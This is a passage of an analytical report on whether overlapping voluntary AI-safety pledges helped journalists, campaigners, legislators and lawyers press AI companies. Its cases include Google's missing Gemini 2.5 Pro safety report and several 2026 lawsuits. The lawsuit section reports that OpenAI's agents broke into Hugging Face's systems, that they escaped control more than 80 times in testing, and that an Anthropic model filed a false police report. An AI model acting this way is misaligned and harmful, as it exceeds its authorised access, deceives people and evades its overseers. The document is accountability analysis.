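The strongest argument that overlap diluted accountability concerns the eight White House promises after January 2025. The Biden administration, which had obtained them, had left office, but the companies had repeated them in Seoul, so Britain, South Korea or any of the six home governments could have asked about them. None had a stronger duty to do so than the others. If the White House pledge had been the only one, it would have been obvious that nobody was responsible for holding the companies to it any more. The practical loss was probably still small, because the Biden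 administration had not set up a system for checking the promises.

Overlap also meant that some follow-up could continue if one government stopped. The OECD scheme opened less than three weeks after Trump took office and did not depend on his support for Biden's commitments. American companies that reported in 2025 answered questions about a G7 pledge after their own government had stopped following up on the White House one.

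The Joint Commitment became easier to check when the White House went back to the same six companies with dates, not when another body asked for a similar promise. The Biden administration could have done the same with its own signatories, as could Britain and South Korea with theirs, and the other pledges did not prevent them from doing so.

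## Did having several pledges help outsiders press companies?

Because officials seldom followed up on the pledges, most of the pressure on companies came from journalists, campaigners, legislators and, later, lawyers. Having several pledges could help these critics by letting them quote more than one text against the same conduct, or turn to a second pledge when a company dismissed a complaint under the first. Judging whether it did help requires checking, in each case, which pledge the critics cited, what they wanted, how the company answered, and whether it then behaved differently.

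### Press questions and scorecards

In July 2024, a year after the first companies signed the White House pledge, *MIT Technology Review* questioned them. It could publish their answers but could not require better ones. Inflection did not reply and faced no visible consequences. The other companies described past work, so their replies cannot show whether the questions led to anything new.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was published for the same anniversary and described adherence as "patchy". Anniversaries and deadlines give journalists a reason to revisit a promise, so a company with several pledges may face this scrutiny more often.

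Scorecards give campaigners something more specific to ask for, so they don't have to argue first about which of a company's many promises applies. Ranking Digital Rights, a project that grades large technology companies on human rights, has published scorecards for years. In 2022 the campaign group Access Now picked one key recommendation from the scorecard and pressed 14 companies to adopt it (Oribhabor, 2022, *RDR Scorecard*).

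The results were modest. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025), the project's first evaluation of the big platforms in three years, covered more than 300 aspects of company policy. It found companies stagnating on their main human rights commitments and in some cases retreating from transparency altogether. They might have retreated further without the campaigns, but a detailed scorecard was evidently not enough to keep them improving.

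The public trackers of the Seoul commitments had a similar limit. METR's list showed which companies had not published a safety framework, but months of being visibly absent from the list did not lead any of them to publish one. Such tracking requires only one pledge, if it specifies a document and a date.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The fullest record of outsiders using the pledges concerns a single Google model. On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, measured the omission against three pledges:

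- Under the White House commitments, Google had promised detailed safety reports on major public releases that beat the state of the art, with a discussion of each model's effects on fairness and bias.
- The G7 code calls on developers to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems, and on suitable and unsuitable uses.
- The Seoul text has similar provisions, and also asks companies to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing a model's risks.

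The White House text described the report most fully, and the question about outsiders came from the Seoul text. Citing both made the complaint stronger than citing either alone would have. But Google and its critics disagreed about the report's date, and none of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote sets one.

Google told the two journalists on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to TIME, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch instead that the release was "experimental" and that a model card (a short document on how a model works and how the developer tested it) would follow when the model went into full production. Days earlier, Google had opened the same model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

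Google published a brief model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, notes that the card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed results. It reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

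Google had promised a report before Nolan and Kahn published their article, so the complaint may have affected only the report's timing, if anything. The pressure is more likely to have led Google to add the sentence about outside testers, because the first card had left them out while journalists were asking about them. Google still did not say whether any government had examined the model.

### The parliamentarians' letter

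In August 2025, members of the British Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures took up the same case. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, carries 63 of their names, although news reports on the day gave the number as 60. The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and cited no other pledge. They made three demands:

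1. Google should define "deployment" so that it includes any model the public can use.
2. It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models.
3. For each release, it should say which government agencies and independent testers were involved, and when they did their testing.

Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It said the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It also told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and disclosed that the UK institute had received the model only after its public release.

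This partly met the third demand, for one model. Google had avoided the question about government testing in April, so persistence produced an answer, though the letter and TIME's questions arrived together and either may have prompted it. The answer also gave the critics new material. The Seoul text commits companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so it is hard to call the institute's late access a clear breach. Neither TIME nor *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports any response to the demands for a definition and a timetable.

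Even if Google has published its reports sooner since the letter, the letter is only one possible reason. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect the same month, and since January 2026 SB 53 has required large developers to publish information with each new model.

Having another pledge besides the White House one clearly helped here. The White House text's passage on reports, as quoted by Nolan and Kahn, does not commit companies to identifying their outside testers, and it would have been odd for British legislators to try to enforce a promise made to an American president. Because Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, they had a natural reason to complain. But they could have written the same letter if Seoul had been the only pledge.

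They also left out an argument that the White House text offered. Google used the label "experimental" to try to separate this release from a proper launch, so they had to argue in the letter that a model anyone can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense". The White House promise was about public releases, and a model offered to hundreds of millions of people is hard to describe as anything else.

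Other signatories of the Seoul commitments had done no better. According to TIME, xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July, and OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, the same delay as Google's first model card. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group was also worried about other apparent violations but had focused on Google because it was close by, with DeepMind's headquarters in London. A pledge is more useful to critics when they have a local connection to the company or the broker, and pledges from several countries make such a connection more likely.

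### Can a broken pledge support a lawsuit?

Pledges are not law, but a company that breaks one could still be taken to court for deceiving the public. American consumer law forbids businesses to do this, even in statements they were not obliged to make. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission can bring such cases, and state attorneys general can bring them under similar state laws.

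A broken promise is usually not enough to prove deception. Skipping a test later doesn't mean a company was lying when it said "We will test our models", so a lawyer would normally need evidence that the company never meant to keep its word. The promise must also matter to the people it supposedly misled, and few customers choose a chatbot because of the commitments agreed in Seoul.

A company's later statements about a pledge may expose it to more legal risk than the pledge itself. If a spokesperson says the company is fulfilling its commitments, or a web page lists its current practices under each pledge, a court can compare those claims about present conduct with the facts. Several pledges may lead companies to make more such statements, which would indirectly help litigants, but only if a statement turned out to be false.

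Florida's case against OpenAI comes close to using a broken promise this way. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, partly under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and is seeking up to $10,000 for each violation. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's own page on parental controls as its first source. Tokenfeed, a news site, reports a further allegation that OpenAI devoted 1 to 2% of its computing power to safety after promising 20%. OpenAI made that promise on its own initiative, so it is not a pledge in the sense used here, but it shows that litigants look for a definite figure to compare with what the company did. The White House, G7 and Seoul texts contain nothing so easy to measure.

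Critics in California can also press companies through SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the document. The Midas Project took a complaint about a softer rule to a place where somebody could enforce it, as Helfer's developing countries had done at the WTO. Its complaint relied on OpenAI's framework and SB 53, and did not need a second pledge.

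### What the Hugging Face lawsuits rest on

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Several of the pledges include promises about testing and security, so critics had an obvious opportunity to use them. Three lawsuits followed that autumn.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on California's computer-crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it alleges that OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, took or used data, and introduced harmful code. It also cites a state law, in force since January, that stops developers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.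 OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The group's legal theory does not depend on any pledge, since breaking into another company's computers can be illegal without one.

In November, lawyers from the same group helped bring the second case on behalf of four non-profit organisations. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. It opens with a series of incidents, including the Hugging Face attack and a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want a court order rather than damages. To sue under this law, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaign groups.

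California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not face that hurdle. His case, filed on 16 November, comes closest of the three to a claim about broken promises. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure, isolated environments. He argues that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping and had failed to follow its own internal policies.

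The opening paragraphs of California's case against OpenAI do not mention any of the AI pledges. The company's own descriptions of its test environment were more useful to Bonta because they bear directly on what went wrong, whereas a general promise to test models before release has little bearing on whether that environment was secure. A pledge could still serve as one more assurance in such a case. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation, so repeating a promise might increase the penalty if a court counted each misleading statement separately.

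Bonta could also demand documents, which nobody could do under the pledges. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September and, by his account, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. But OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the attack OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. If so, OpenAI did change its conduct, but most plausibly because of the attack and the scrutiny that followed, since its critics had not relied on the pledges.

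### How often did critics combine pledges?

| Case | Pledge cited | What critics wanted | Company's answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MIT Technology Review*, July 2024 | White House | An account of progress | Six of seven companies replied | No known change |
| Journalists on Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | White House, G7 and Seoul | A safety report; whether governments had tested the model | Google had tested it, and a report was coming | Google published reports in stages and mentioned unnamed testers |
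| UK parliamentarians, August 2025 | Seoul | A definition, a timetable and the testers' names | Google was keeping its commitments | Google named testers for that model |
| Midas Project, February 2026 | None; OpenAI's own framework | That OpenAI follow the framework | OpenAI disputed the reading | No known change |
| California, November 2026 | None in the opening of the complaint | A court order and penalties | The suit singles OpenAI out | OpenAI says it had already strengthened its safeguards |

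Only the Gemini complaint of April 2025 used more than one pledge. No critics failed with one pledge and then tried another. The parliamentarians' letter somewhat resembles this, because Google had left questions unanswered in the spring, but the critics went from three pledges to one. PauseAI used Google's failure to answer the journalists as its evidence that the company had broken the Seoul promise to explain who was involved in its testing.

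Critics may have made other complaints in private, and five cases are too few to give a reliable rate. But the cases suggest that the benefit of overlap has so far been mostly potential, because critics had more grounds for complaint than they used.

One reason may be that a single broken promise is easier to explain to the public than three. Keeping the pledges apart also takes some effort. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who criticised Google in Nolan and Kahn's article, referred to pledges made "in 2024" to follow the G7 code, but the G7 had issued that code in 2023, and the 2024 pledge was the one from Seoul. Both TIME and Nolan's August article put the Seoul summit in February 2024, three months too early. These mistakes did not weaken the complaint, because companies had promised much the same thing in each text. For the same reason, critics often gain little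 by quoting a second text.

### Did companies answer with a different pledge?

Having several pledges could also help a company, because if it were accused of breaking one, it could reply that it had kept another. No company did this in any of the five cases. Google came closest when it said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It was accused of breaking particular paragraphs, and it answered with a claim about all its commitments. A company with only one pledge would find it harder to reply so generally.

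OpenAI used a different defence in 2025, when it decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. According to Nolan, the company said the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning systems o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The July 2023 White House promises and the Seoul commitments both focus on models at or beyond the frontier, so OpenAI could use the same defence for both.

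A critic would have needed a pledge with a wider scope. Canada's code might have applied, but OpenAI had never signed it. The G7 code was a better option because it calls for public reports on "advanced" AI systems and OpenAI had agreed to report under it. Nolan does not mention anyone making that argument.
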